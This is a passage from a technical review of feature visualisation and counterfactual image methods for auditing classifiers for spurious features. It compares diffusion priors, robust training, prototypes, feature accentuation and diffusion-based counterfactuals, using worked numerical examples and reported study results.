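where $p$ is the distribution of natural images, $s$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour it. Suppose 1% of images contain the feature and have an activation of 5, while the rest have 0. With $\beta = 1$, images with the feature become $e^5 \approx 148$ times more likely relative to the others, so they make up about 60% of the sample. A diffusion model stands in for $p$. At each step the program predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation, and shifts the unfinished image accordingly.

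They tested this on 100 features from DINOv3, a large vision network, after adjusting each method to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated sets of images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a common concept, without knowing which method had produced them. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, an earlier method based on prompts. This is fairly good evidence that the new method's images are clearer, but the study was small and did not involve class logits.

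The classifier steers the image towards activating the unit, and the diffusion model determines the rest of the image. Zhou and colleagues admit that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses. In the weight-3 example, their method would also hide the fine patterns if the diffusion model assigned them a low probability.

### Changing the classifier

A robust classifier gives clear pictures with little or no prior. In the example, suppose someone can change an image only by a small total amount $\varepsilon$. Changing the coarse pattern raises the score by at most $3\varepsilon$, while spreading the change over the 100 fine patterns can raise it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2} = 5\varepsilon$. The classifier is therefore more vulnerable to changes in the fine patterns, so robust training reduces their weights. If it reduces each from 0.5 to 0.05,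 the equal penalty gives the same clear picture as the tenfold penalty did before. The picture now accurately reflects the robust classifier's weights, but not the original classifier's.

Neuhaus and colleagues relied on this when they optimised pictures starting from a grey image. But robust and standard classifiers can use texture differently. Augustin and colleagues generated images that a robust vision transformer classified confidently and to which a standard one gave no confidence. The objects in them kept their shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. A picture from a robust classifier may therefore understate how much a standard one relies on texture.

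Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*, changed the training photographs instead. They trained four copies of ResNet-18 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with 20 classes and an exact outline of every object. The first copy used the original photographs, the second used photographs with black backgrounds, the third used photographs with backgrounds of random noise, and the fourth used an equal mix of originals and photographs with black backgrounds. They then tested all four on ordinary photographs.

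| Training photographs | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Optimised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.49% | 94.81% | Mostly static |
| Black background | 99.62% | 83.55% | Cats' ears and eyes; an orange pot with green leaves |
| Noise background | 99.69% | 78.95% | Sharper edges, but no recognisable cat |
| Half black, half original | 99.95% | 88.84% | Recognisable objects with some surroundings |

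The pictures became recognisable in two of the three cases, but the classifiers got worse. Their error rate on ordinary photographs rose from about 5% to between 11% and 21%. Accuracy improved only on the training photographs, by less than half a percentage point. Contrary to their own validation figures, Nielsen and colleagues conclude that their training approaches improved overall accuracy, with the mixed photographs giving the best result.

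They judged the pictures by eye and did not test whether other people found them easier to understand. They argue that better training can make pictures clearer without the distortion that penalties cause, but they applied a squared penalty to every picture. The penalty was the same for all four classifiers, so the comparison between them is fair, but a prior influenced even the clearest pictures.

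A more serious problem for an audit is that the clear pictures come from a different classifier from the original. A classifier trained without backgrounds can't learn that feeders go with hummingbirds, so its picture of a bird wouldn't show whether the original classifier uses feeders. The pictures of a potted plant hint at this, because they include part of the table or platform underneath when the classifier was trained on the mixed set, but not when it was trained only on black backgrounds.

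### Choosing a method

| Method | What the method supplies | What the classifier supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | A preference for smooth images | The choice among smooth patterns |
| Random shifts | A preference for patterns that survive small movements | Its response to each pattern after the movement |
| Fourier parameterisation | Faster changes to coarse waves; typical colour combinations | The direction of every change |
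| MACO | The strength of every wave | The position of the waves |
| Generator or diffusion model | Realistic objects, lighting and surroundings | A preference among the images it can draw |
| VITAL | The mix of features in 50 photographs or patches | The channels that describe them, and their relevance if LRP is used |
| DEXTER | The look of every word | A preference among words |
| Robust training | New weights, and so a new classifier | The whole picture, apart from any remaining penalty |

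An analyst studying a particular classifier should start with random shifts and the Fourier parameterisation, since they add the least content. If the result is unreadable, MACO or a diffusion model may help identify the feature. The analyst should also keep the noisy picture and record the score of each version. In the weight-3 example, only the fall in score from 34 to 11.5 would indicate to someone looking at the clear picture that most of the original score came from patterns that are no longer visible.

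## How an optimised picture misleads

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, published optimised pictures of dumbbells with muscular arms attached to the weights. They concluded that their network had failed to separate the dumbbell from the person lifting it, perhaps because it had never seen a dumbbell without an arm. If they were right, the arm shows a feature the classifier uses to recognise dumbbells. But the optimisation method can also add things to a picture, so the arm could be a product of the method instead.

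### The arm and the dumbbell

The arm in the optimised picture is evidence of a spurious feature if it appeared because the classifier's score depends on arms. It isn't evidence about the classifier if the prior added it, or if it appeared because the procedure was optimising several pictures together.

In this case, the arm probably came from the classifier. Mordvintsev and his co-authors started from random noise and used a prior that kept the image's statistics close to those of photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. This prior favours smooth shapes but contains no information about arms. A diffusion model, by contrast, might produce an arm whichever classifier was used.

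Later work also provides some indirect support. Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet classes with harmful spurious features and collected photographs that show only those features. *SpurLens* (2025), which looks for spurious features in language models that accept images, reuses the 100 classes, including "dumbbell". So later classifiers had some harmful spurious feature for dumbbells, though it may not have been the arm.

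The pictures don't show how much the arm contributes to the score, and Mordvintsev and colleagues report no test of this. The simplest test, as with a feeder in a heatmap, is to paint over the arm, then an equally large area elsewhere, and compare how far the logit falls in each case.

The analyst then needs photographs, including some of arms without dumbbells. Suppose the average "dumbbell" logits are:

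| Photographs | With an arm | Without an arm |
|---|---|---|
| With a dumbbell | 12 | 9 |
| Without a dumbbell | 5 | 2 |

Here an arm adds 3 to the logit whether or not there is a dumbbell. If the photographs of arms alone had averaged 2 instead of 5, the arm would raise the logit only next to a dumbbell. Whether the arm is harmful also depends on the logits of the other classes. A feature can also raise the score without being evidence for the class. For example, the two-pixel classifier's optimised picture includes a dark background pixel.

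### Merged and missing forms

Photographs of one class can look very different, but the procedure usually produces a single picture. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of dogs, which a classifier should recognise both from a close-up of the face and from a wide view of the whole body. An optimised picture may combine the two views or leave one out.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two forms of a class in a picture, and the prior limits them to $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$. Two classifiers could use them as follows:

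$$S_1 = 3a + 2b, \qquad S_2 = \max(3a,\,2b).$$

The best picture for the first classifier has $a = 0.83$ and $b = 0.55$, so it mixes the two forms, even if no photograph contains both. The best picture for the second classifier has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it leaves out the second form, although that form alone could raise the score to 2. If the missing form is a hummingbird feeder, an auditor who relies on one picture of the class will miss it. Neuhaus and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting each class logit into many components and making a separate picture for each.

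*Feature Visualization* gives an example of an optimised picture that showed only part of what a neuron responds to. The simplest picture for the neuron showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several pictures together, penalising similarity between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

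Joint optimisation can introduce errors of its own. Suppose the procedure makes two pictures and maximises

$$S(x_1) + S(x_2) - 4\,\mathrm{sim}(x_1, x_2),$$

where the last term measures how similar they are, up to 1. Two identical pictures that score 10 each give a total of 16. If adding eyes to one of them lowers its score to 9.5 but reduces the similarity to 0.6, the total rises to 17.1. The procedure therefore adds the eyes even though they lower the classifier's score. *Feature Visualization* reports that unrelated features, such as eyes, do appear in this way. The analyst can detect them by painting them out and scoring that picture again without the similarity term.

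### Exaggerated features

The procedure keeps strengthening a feature for as long as that raises the score, so the feature can become far stronger than in any photograph. Zhou and colleagues call such extreme pictures "super-stimuli". Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that optimised pictures produced much higher activations than photographs in an ordinary ResNet-50. The gap was smaller in a robust network, where a few photographs activated a unit slightly more than its optimised picture did.

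Exaggeration can also give a wrong idea of which feature matters. Take the score

$$S = u + 10\max(0,\; t-3),$$

and suppose that features $u$ and $t$ have strengths between 0 and 2 in every photograph. In photographs, $t$ never reaches 3, so only $u$ affects the score. If the procedure can raise both strengths to 10, $u$ contributes 10 and $t$ contributes 70. The picture will mostly show $t$, which has no effect on how the classifier handles any of the photographs.

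Neuhaus and colleagues guard against this by limiting the total change from the grey starting image. The square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed 30. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows a typical change of about 0.08 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If no limit was set, the analyst can compare the picture's logit with those of the training photographs. If the photographs of a class have logits between 8 and 25 and the picture has a logit of 90, the picture is a poor guide to how strong a feature is in ordinary use, and possibly to which features matter.

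### Scenery from the prior

A strong prior can fill a picture with plausible content that doesn't affect the score. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this by guiding a diffusion model with both the activation of a unit in DINOv3 and a CLIP measure of how well the image matched a fixed text prompt.

| Picture | Activation of the unit | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| Second | 16.7 | 10.1 |
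| Third | 17.7 | 31.3 |
| Fourth | 16.1 | 40.8 |

The pictures' content changed considerably while the activation stayed about the same. A viewer who saw only the fourth picture could easily attribute the whole scene to the unit, even though much of it came from the prompt. The researchers chose this prompt deliberately, but a diffusion model's built-in tendencies could have a similar effect.

Realistic scenery can hide a spurious feature as well as suggest a false one. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training photographs in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. If the optimised picture shows a realistic cow on grass, most viewers will conclude that the unit detects cows, because nothing in the picture indicates that the cow is irrelevant. To find out, the analyst has to remove the cow and measure the unit's response again.

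### Missing details and substitute classifiers

Penalties on fine patterns cause the opposite problem because they hide details that affect the score, as in the weight-3 example. An analyst can estimate how much this matters by blurring photographs of the class until they have about as little fine detail as the optimised picture. If the average logit falls from 12 to 11, the picture probably leaves out little that matters. If it falls to 5, the classifier may rely heavily on details that the picture cannot show, although some of the fall could occur because blurred photographs differ from the training images.

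A picture made with a robust classifier has less of this problem, but Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that not every classifier picks up every spurious feature. The auditor should therefore treat a feeder in the robust classifier's picture as a hypothesis to test on the ordinary one. The ordinary classifier may also use a spurious feature that robust training removed, and the robust classifier's pictures wouldn't show it.

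### Comparing pictures and photographs inside the network

A picture can get a high score for a class even if the network's earlier layers respond to it differently than they do to photographs of that class. In a paper that first appeared in 2023, Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, the network used in *Feature Visualization*. They chose ten classes at random, made ten pictures of each with the standard method, and recorded the activations in every layer. They focused on class logits because, unlike for units inside the network, it is clear which photographs should produce high values.

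For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a picture and those for photographs of its class. They put the result on a scale set by the photographs:

$$\frac{s_{\text{picture}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{picture}}$ is the average correlation between pictures and photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. If the three values are 0.42, 0.50 and 0.40, the result is 0.2. A result of 1 means the pictures are as similar to photographs of their class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means they are only as similar as photographs of different classes are to each other.

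For roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the result was close to 0. In those layers, an optimised picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain this. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In nearly every layer, two photographs of the same kind from these collections were still much more alike than an optimised picture and an ImageNet photograph of its class. But the optimised pictures might be even further from ImageNet than these photographs are.

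Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised pictures do not explain how a network processes photographs. That is fair for the whole path from pixels to logit, but too strong if the question is only which features raise the logit. A picture of a beak on a plain field should activate different units from a photograph that also contains a branch, a sky and a wing. Some of the difference could therefore come from showing one feature alone, which is what an analyst wants from an optimised picture. The low similarity in the middle layers is harder to explain this way, because many of those layers respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain a cat's parts.

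Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised pictures mislead, while its answers on photographs stay almost the same.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what a perfect optimised picture would let a person predict about the score of a new image. They assumed that the person knows the images with the highest and lowest scores, and what those scores are.

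The difficulty already appears with one input. Let $x$ be the fraction of a feeder that is in view, from 0 to 1, and consider two classifiers:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\,2x).$$

Both classifiers give their lowest score, 0, when there is no feeder and their highest, 1, when there is a whole feeder, so their optimised pictures could be identical. When half a feeder is in view, the first classifier gives 0 and the second gives 1. A person predicting these two scores from identical pictures would make the same prediction for both, and would be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Someone who always guessed 0.5 without looking at the pictures would do just as well.

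They proved that the same problem affects neural networks in general, including trained ones. For any way of interpreting the two images, there is another network with the same images and scores for which the interpretation does no better than always guessing the midpoint. Someone with only the two images also can't be sure of correctly answering the easier question of whether a new image scores closer to the maximum or the minimum.

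The highest- and lowest-scoring images may not be enough to predict how a classifier scores another image, even if it is known to be a weighted sum of two pixels. An image with a white first pixel (1) and a black second pixel (0) gets the highest score from both $S = x_1$ and $S = 1 - x_2$, and the reverse image gets the lowest from both. But if both pixels are white, the first classifier gives 1 and the second gives 0. The two images are enough for a weighted sum of one input, or for a score that never changes. If the score is known to change slowly from one image to the next, they can sometimes show whether another image's score is closer to the highest or the lowest.

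These worst-case results show that a picture can't guarantee correct predictions, but not how often predictions from pictures are wrong for networks trained on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, but point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could plausibly produce.

They also looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the gradient changed direction at the start of an optimisation. People found the units easier to interpret when the direction changed less (a correlation of −0.36). But a second measure, based on how straight the whole path was, had almost no correlation with how easily people interpreted the units (0.02). The researchers describe the evidence as very preliminary.

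### Prototypes closer to photographs

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) replied to the first version of the paper by making pictures that do produce activations like those of photographs inside the network. To make these pictures, which they call prototypes, they start from random pixels and adjust them until the network gives every class about the same probability. They then raise the chosen class's logit over 512 steps, with a smoothness penalty and large random changes of size, angle and position. They adjust the pixels directly because they found that the Fourier parameterisation made pictures less representative of the class.

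One study tested 11 random classes on two networks. For each class, it averaged the activations of 100 photographs in every layer, then calculated the rank correlation between that average and the activations of various images.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the class | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

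By this measure, the prototypes were slightly closer to the class average than real photographs were. Three pictures made with the standard method for ResNet-18, of a mosquito net, an Alaskan malamute and a flute, had correlations of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31, while the prototypes for the same classes had 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54. Tagade and Rumbelow also measured the total difference in activations, which reflects their size as well as their order, and found that the prototypes were closer than photographs in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 in InceptionV1.

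This is a good answer to the claim that optimised pictures necessarily take a different path through the network. However, Tagade and Rumbelow used the same measure, rank correlation, to choose their settings. They tried 125 combinations of random changes on the goldfish class and kept the one with the highest correlation. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, so the improvement does carry over to other classes, but a high correlation is less surprising because they selected for it.

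The comparison with an average also favours the prototypes. A blend of many faces is closer to the average face than almost any real face is, but it is not a better photograph of a face. Geirhos and colleagues compared pictures with individual photographs, a harder test. But a prototype showing a realistic cow on grass would do well on either test, even if the classifier used only the grass.

Tagade and Rumbelow's more useful evidence comes from predictions they checked on photographs. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while its prototype for "mortarboard" showed only a faint face. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns better on lighter-skinned people, and that a face would make it mistake a mortarboard for a gown.

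| Photographs | Correct answers | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned people in gowns | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Darker-skinned people in gowns | 60% | 0.54 |
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face, no gown | 70.5% | 0.25 |

The result for skin colour is weak because, with the 50 photographs collected for each group, the difference of 12.5 points has a margin of error of about 18 points. The result for faces is more convincing, because accuracy fell by almost 22 points and the probability of "academic gown" rose fivefold. The photographs with faces may have differed in other ways, such as the size of the hat, so editing a face into the same photograph would be a better test.

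Tagade and Rumbelow accept that they can't prove optimised pictures will always be useful. They argue that accuracy tests have the same weakness, since two classifiers can agree on every test photograph and still differ on the next one. That is true, but a test set measures the classifier on thousands of photographs, while an optimised picture shows one extreme case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, which is also how Tagade and Rumbelow used theirs.

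### Checks on an optimised picture

An analyst who finds an arm in an optimised picture of a dumbbell should first repeat the optimisation from several starting points. If the arm appears in nine of ten pictures, it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. If it appears in only two, the classifier may still use it, because the procedure may have raised the score in other ways in the remaining eight.

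Repeating the run doesn't rule out an effect of the prior, because the prior is the same each time. The next check is to use several priors with different preferences, such as random shifts alone, MACO and a diffusion model. An arm that appears with random shifts alone probably comes from the classifier. An arm that appears only with the diffusion model could have been added by that prior, or it could be a real feature that the weaker methods failed to draw clearly. The number of steps should vary too, since Geirhos and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose it and that people tend to pick whatever looks best.

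The analyst should record each optimised picture's logit alongside those of ordinary photographs of the class, then remove the arm and record the logit again. If a picture with an arm drawn by a diffusion model scores 18 both with and without the arm, the arm is extraneous signal, however realistic it looks. If removing the arm lowers the logit in pictures made with several priors, it is worth collecting photographs.

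The photographs should show the suspected feature without the class object, and control photographs should leave out the feature but otherwise be as similar as possible. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 photographs of bare arms in a gym as "dumbbell", but only 1 of 100 photographs of bare legs in the same gym. The gym can't explain the difference, so the arm is very probably a harmful spurious feature.

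## Starting the optimisation from a real photograph

An arm in an optimised picture of a dumbbell may be a feature the classifier really uses, but it is hard to connect to the classifier's decision about any particular photograph. An analyst can make that connection by starting the optimisation from that photograph instead of from grey or random pixels. The result shows where a feature is, as a heatmap does, and also what it looks like. Some methods strengthen a feature in the photograph. Others produce a counterfactual image by changing the photograph as little as possible until the classifier gives a different answer.

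### Why the smallest change is invisible

The simplest way to make a counterfactual image is to raise the probability of another class $y$ while penalising distance from the photograph $x_0$:

$$\arg\max_x\; \log p(y\mid x) - \lambda\lVert x-x_0\rVert_2^2 .$$

With an ordinary classifier, the result usually looks exactly like the photograph. Suppose the logit for "bee" is 2 below the logit for "hummingbird", and the gradient of the difference between them is 0.002 or −0.002 for each of the 150,528 pixel values. Shifting every value by 0.0066 in the direction that favours "bee" closes the gap. That is less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which is too little to notice. The distance from the photograph, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 2.6. Painting over the bird's beak might change 1,500 values by 0.5 each, a distance of 19, so the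 procedure makes the smaller, invisible change instead.

Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that such a change flips the classifier's answer without revealing any concept the classifier relies on. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, because unnatural objects then appear all over the picture, as *Feature Accentuation* reports. A useful method has to measure distance differently, use a robust classifier, or allow only realistic images.

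### Feature accentuation

Feature accentuation measures distance inside the network. It maximises

$$f_v(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\big\rVert ,$$

where $f_v$ is the chosen unit or logit, $f_\ell$ is the list of activations in an early layer, and $\tau$ is a random crop with some added noise. Each step averages over 16 such crops and applies the same crop to the new image and the photograph. The method uses the Fourier parameterisation and starts from the waves that make up the photograph.

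The second term keeps the result near the original by penalising changes in the network's early activations, which works better than penalising changes in pixels. If four background pixels in a row all have a brightness of 0.50, raising them all to 0.52 gives a pixel distance of 0.04. Raising only every second one gives 0.028, so a pixel penalty is lower for faint stripes than for a uniform change. But the early layers of a network respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, and so do people. Measured by those differences, the uniform change has a distance of 0 and the stripes have a distance of 0.035. A penalty on early activations therefore discourages faint patterns in the background, and the visible changes concentrate on the parts that affect the unit.

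If $\lambda$ is too small, the method changes the whole photograph, and if $\lambda$ is too large, it makes no visible change. The useful range differs between networks but hardly varies between photographs, so an analyst needs to find it only once for each network.

The paper applies the method to misclassified photographs. One network labelled a barber shop as a truck, and altering the photograph to strengthen the "truck" logit suggested that the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. In an archery photograph labelled "chainsaw", the orange tips of the arrows resembled a chainsaw's handle and the grey shafts resembled its blade. Covering the curtain and measuring the "truck" logit would test the first explanation.

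The method can also add a feature that the photograph lacks. When the researchers strengthened the logits that a photograph of an iguana lowered most, parts of a school bus appeared on the iguana, although nothing in the photograph had counted as evidence for one. Conversely, a photograph that already shows a feature at full strength will barely change. The amount of change is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the photograph contained.

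The paper's remedy is to show the changes only where a heatmap indicates that the original photograph activated the unit. The heatmap's scale comes from many photographs. An ordinary heatmap is scaled to its own brightest region, so some region always looks important. If the lower and upper cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.6, a region with a heatmap value of 0.3 shows the change at (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 25% strength, and a region below 0.2 doesn't show it at all. A photograph of an iguana with no evidence for a school bus could therefore remain unchanged. But errors in the heatmap also affect this mask. If Grad-CAM highlights a strip that the network can't use, the mask won't hide an invented feature there.

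### Evidence for feature accentuation

The paper tested whether InceptionV1 processes the altered images as it does ordinary photographs. For each setting of $\lambda$, the researchers altered 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes and compared the activations in every layer. On average, the altered images were more similar to other photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other. This partly answers the objection of Geirhos and colleagues that optimised pictures take an unnatural path through the network. However, the researchers only strengthened the class that each photograph already showed, so the test doesn't cover an iguana with parts of a school bus, or a barber shop that the network mistook for a truck, the kind of case an analyst is more likely to investigate.

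In a second experiment, people tried to predict the responses of 50 units. For each unit, the researchers chose an image that activated it strongly but was unlike the image that activated it most. People then guessed which of two other images, both similar to the researchers' image, would activate the unit. Each of three groups had about 98 people.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Units for which it was best, counting ties |
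|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| The image that activated the unit most | 55.9% | 14 |
| Feature accentuation | 58.4% | 22 |

The paper reports that feature accentuation was significantly better on average ($p = 0.021$), but guessing would give 50% accuracy, so people still understood little about these units. For 17 of the units, people did at least as well with no explanation as with either kind. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and the results might be better for a class logit.

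### The feature attack

Singla and Feizi used a feature attack to bring out the wires in their photograph of a cougar. It raises a unit's value as far as possible within a fixed distance of the photograph:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\phi_j(x_0+\delta).$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the value of the unit, $\delta$ is the change and $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed. The method needs a robust classifier, because with an ordinary one most of the change would go into fine patterns, as in the weight-3 example.

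Most of the background can stay as it was, so an object that grows or sharpens is easier to notice than under a broad heatmap. But a larger unit value doesn't always mean more evidence for the class. Augustin and colleagues tried the attack on units that Singla and Feizi had labelled as spurious, including one for "fiddler crab" that responds to sand. The attack raised the units' values more than Augustin and colleagues' own method did, but the pictures contained mostly artificial patterns, and the classifier usually became less confident in the class. An analyst should therefore record the class logit as well as the unit's value.

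Strengthening a feature also doesn't show that the feature is necessary for the classification. Suppose a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder has a hummingbird logit of 12, and the next-highest class has a logit of 8. If enlarging the feeder raises the hummingbird logit to 14 but removing it only lowers the logit to 11, the feeder affects the score but isn't necessary for the answer. Feature accentuation has the same limitation, so the analyst has to weaken the feature as well as strengthen it.

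### Counterfactuals from a diffusion model

Augustin and colleagues use Stable Diffusion to keep their counterfactual images realistic, so the method works with ordinary classifiers. They first find the starting noise and text inputs from which Stable Diffusion can redraw the photograph. A second model writes a caption, such as "an image of a dog at the beach", and the program replaces "dog" with the new class, say "cat", while keeping the layout. It then adjusts the noise and the text inputs to maximise

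$$\log p(y\mid x) - w\,\big\lVert (1-S)\odot(x-x_0)\big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

plus a similar penalty on the diffusion model's compressed version of the image. The mask $S$ is close to 1 on the object and 0 on the background. Changing a background value by 0.2 costs $0.04w$, while the same change on the object costs almost nothing.

This keeps the background steady, but it also decides in advance where the picture can change. Suppose a classifier calls a photograph "hummingbird" because of the feeder, and the analyst asks for the nearest image it would call "bee". The penalty protects the feeder, so the method will redraw the bird even if removing the feeder would have been enough. The program also puts the cat into the caption before the classifier has any influence, so some of the cat's details may be unrelated to the classifier.

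The method works better when the question is about the object itself. CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as "steel arch bridge". Augustin and colleagues started from some of these and searched for versions that CLIP would label "viaduct". The search mainly changed the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP had learned to separate the classes by shape. A heatmap that highlighted the arch would not have shown whether its shape or its material caused the mistake.

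Augustin and colleagues also asked people to rate counterfactuals of randomly selected images. They made these counterfactuals with their own method and with DVCE, an earlier diffusion method that relies on a robust classifier.

| Statement about the counterfactual image | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| It is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| It shows meaningful features of the new class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
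| It changes mainly the class object | 73.8% | 89.1% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of cases and DVCE in 18.1%, and rated them equal in the rest. These ratings show that DiG-IN's images look better, but they don't test whether people understood the classifier. If a classifier recognised hummingbirds by their feeders, an accurate counterfactual would add a feeder, and many people would deny that the image showed a meaningful feature of a hummingbird. The third statement describes something the penalty enforces, so a high rating mainly shows that the penalty works.

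### Changing the background and keeping the object

To study spurious features, Augustin and colleagues reversed the mask to protect the object and let the background change, then raised or lowered the value of one unit. Raising the unit associated with "fiddler crab" made the sand more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. A unit associated with "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed a lot.

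This is much better evidence than a heatmap of the sand, because it shows what happens when the sand is removed. Augustin and colleagues think it strongly suggests that both features are harmful. But a harmful spurious feature has to trigger the class without the animal, and here the animal is still in the picture, so sand might matter only in combination with a crab.

They tested this more directly for the class "great white shark" by optimising photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to increase a component of the shark logit that Neuhaus and colleagues had identified as harmful. The surface of the water changed and the classifier predicted "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. Photographs of similar water are still worth collecting, since the optimisation may have given the water a texture that real water rarely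 has.

### True and false counterfactuals

Delzer and Bender distinguish true counterfactuals, which change the feature that defines the class, from false ones, which change something else. Their example is a classifier that detects whether a person is smiling. In its training data, photographs of smiling people usually had a bold watermark in the corner, and the other photographs had a fainter one. If the starting photograph shows a person who isn't smiling, a true counterfactual changes the mouth into a smile, while a false one only makes the watermark bolder.

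"False" refers to the new label, because the person still isn't smiling. But the picture is accurate about the classifier, and it is the more useful of the two to an auditor. LRP heatmaps had also coloured the watermark in this case, but the counterfactual shows that the classifier responds to how bold the watermark is.

Other features are harder to show in a heatmap. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) mention the absence of an object, the colour profile of an image, and sensitivity to size or position in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. For example, a cancer classifier for tissue slides can learn to recognise the hospital from its scanner or stain. Like overall lightness, a stain may have no specific location to colour in a heatmap, but a counterfactual can change the stain without changing the cells. A pathologist must still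 judge whether the cells have changed in a way that matters for the diagnosis.

The same paper uses counterfactuals to repair classifiers. A person who knows the subject, or a program standing in for one, sorts the counterfactuals into true and false. The false ones are added to the training set with their original label, so the set now includes faces with bold watermarks labelled "not smiling". If 30 of 100 counterfactuals are true before the repair and 80 are true afterwards, the classifier probably depends less on the watermark.

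Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others on small collections of photographs with strong spurious correlations, and found that it improved classifiers most consistently. Bender helped develop the method, so an independent comparison would be welcome. Delzer and Bender also found it hard to choose settings for any of the methods, because the validation photographs contained very few exceptions to the spurious correlations.

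### Subtracting the photograph

An analyst can find the changes by subtracting the original photograph from the counterfactual. A background branch that didn't change will be absent from the difference image, however conspicuous it is in the photograph. A heatmap can't guarantee this, as the experiments with logos that favoured neither class showed. In the watermark example, the difference image contains mainly the mouth for the true counterfactual and mainly the watermark for the false one.

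When a diffusion model produces the counterfactual, some of the difference from the original photograph may come from redrawing the image rather than from the edit. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, note that one common way of finding the starting noise smooths the image and loses fine detail. To control for this, the analyst can have the model redraw the photograph without any edit and subtract that version from the counterfactual.

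Subtraction also leaves suppressors in the difference image. The two-pixel classifier's score is $S = x_1 - x_2$, so an empty scene in bright sun, where both pixels are 3, has a score of 0. The nearest image with a score of 1 has pixels of 3.5 and 2.5. Both pixels have changed by 0.5, so the difference image gives the background as much weight as the bird, although the background is no evidence for a bird. Changing only the sunlight would again reveal the mistake.

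Correlated details cause similar trouble. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair often goes with being female and wearing heavy makeup. A counterfactual for "blond" may therefore change the hair, the makeup and the apparent sex together. The difference image will show all these changes, and the analyst can't tell which one changed the classifier's answer.

### One concept at a time

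The method of Bender, Kunz and their co-authors, published in October 2026, tries to change one concept and leave the rest alone. A fixed network turns the photograph into a list of numbers $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$, each ideally representing one concept, and $c_k$ measures how strongly concept $k$ is present. The edit is

$$z' = z + (c'_k-c_k)\,v_k ,$$

and a diffusion model draws the image that corresponds to $z'$. The new strength $c'_k$ is the highest or lowest value found in a set of real photographs. If blondness has a strength of 0.3 in one photograph and reaches 2 in the set, the method adds 1.7 times the blondness direction. It needs no gradients, and on CelebA it makes about 14 images a second, whereas the strongest gradient-based method makes one in about 50 seconds.

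To find out which concepts a classifier uses, the program first predicts which edits should flip the classifier's answer. It then generates the edited images, runs the classifier on them, and checks that the intended concept changed in the right direction. Bender and colleagues tested this on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, after selecting its training photographs so that a jet of water would be a shortcut. The program predicted 444 flips for the water jet, of which 109 occurred and 92 also passed the concept check. For a concept that an automatic tool had labelled "hertfordshire", it predicted 309 flips and confirmed only 4. A ranking based on predictions alone would have put that concept second.

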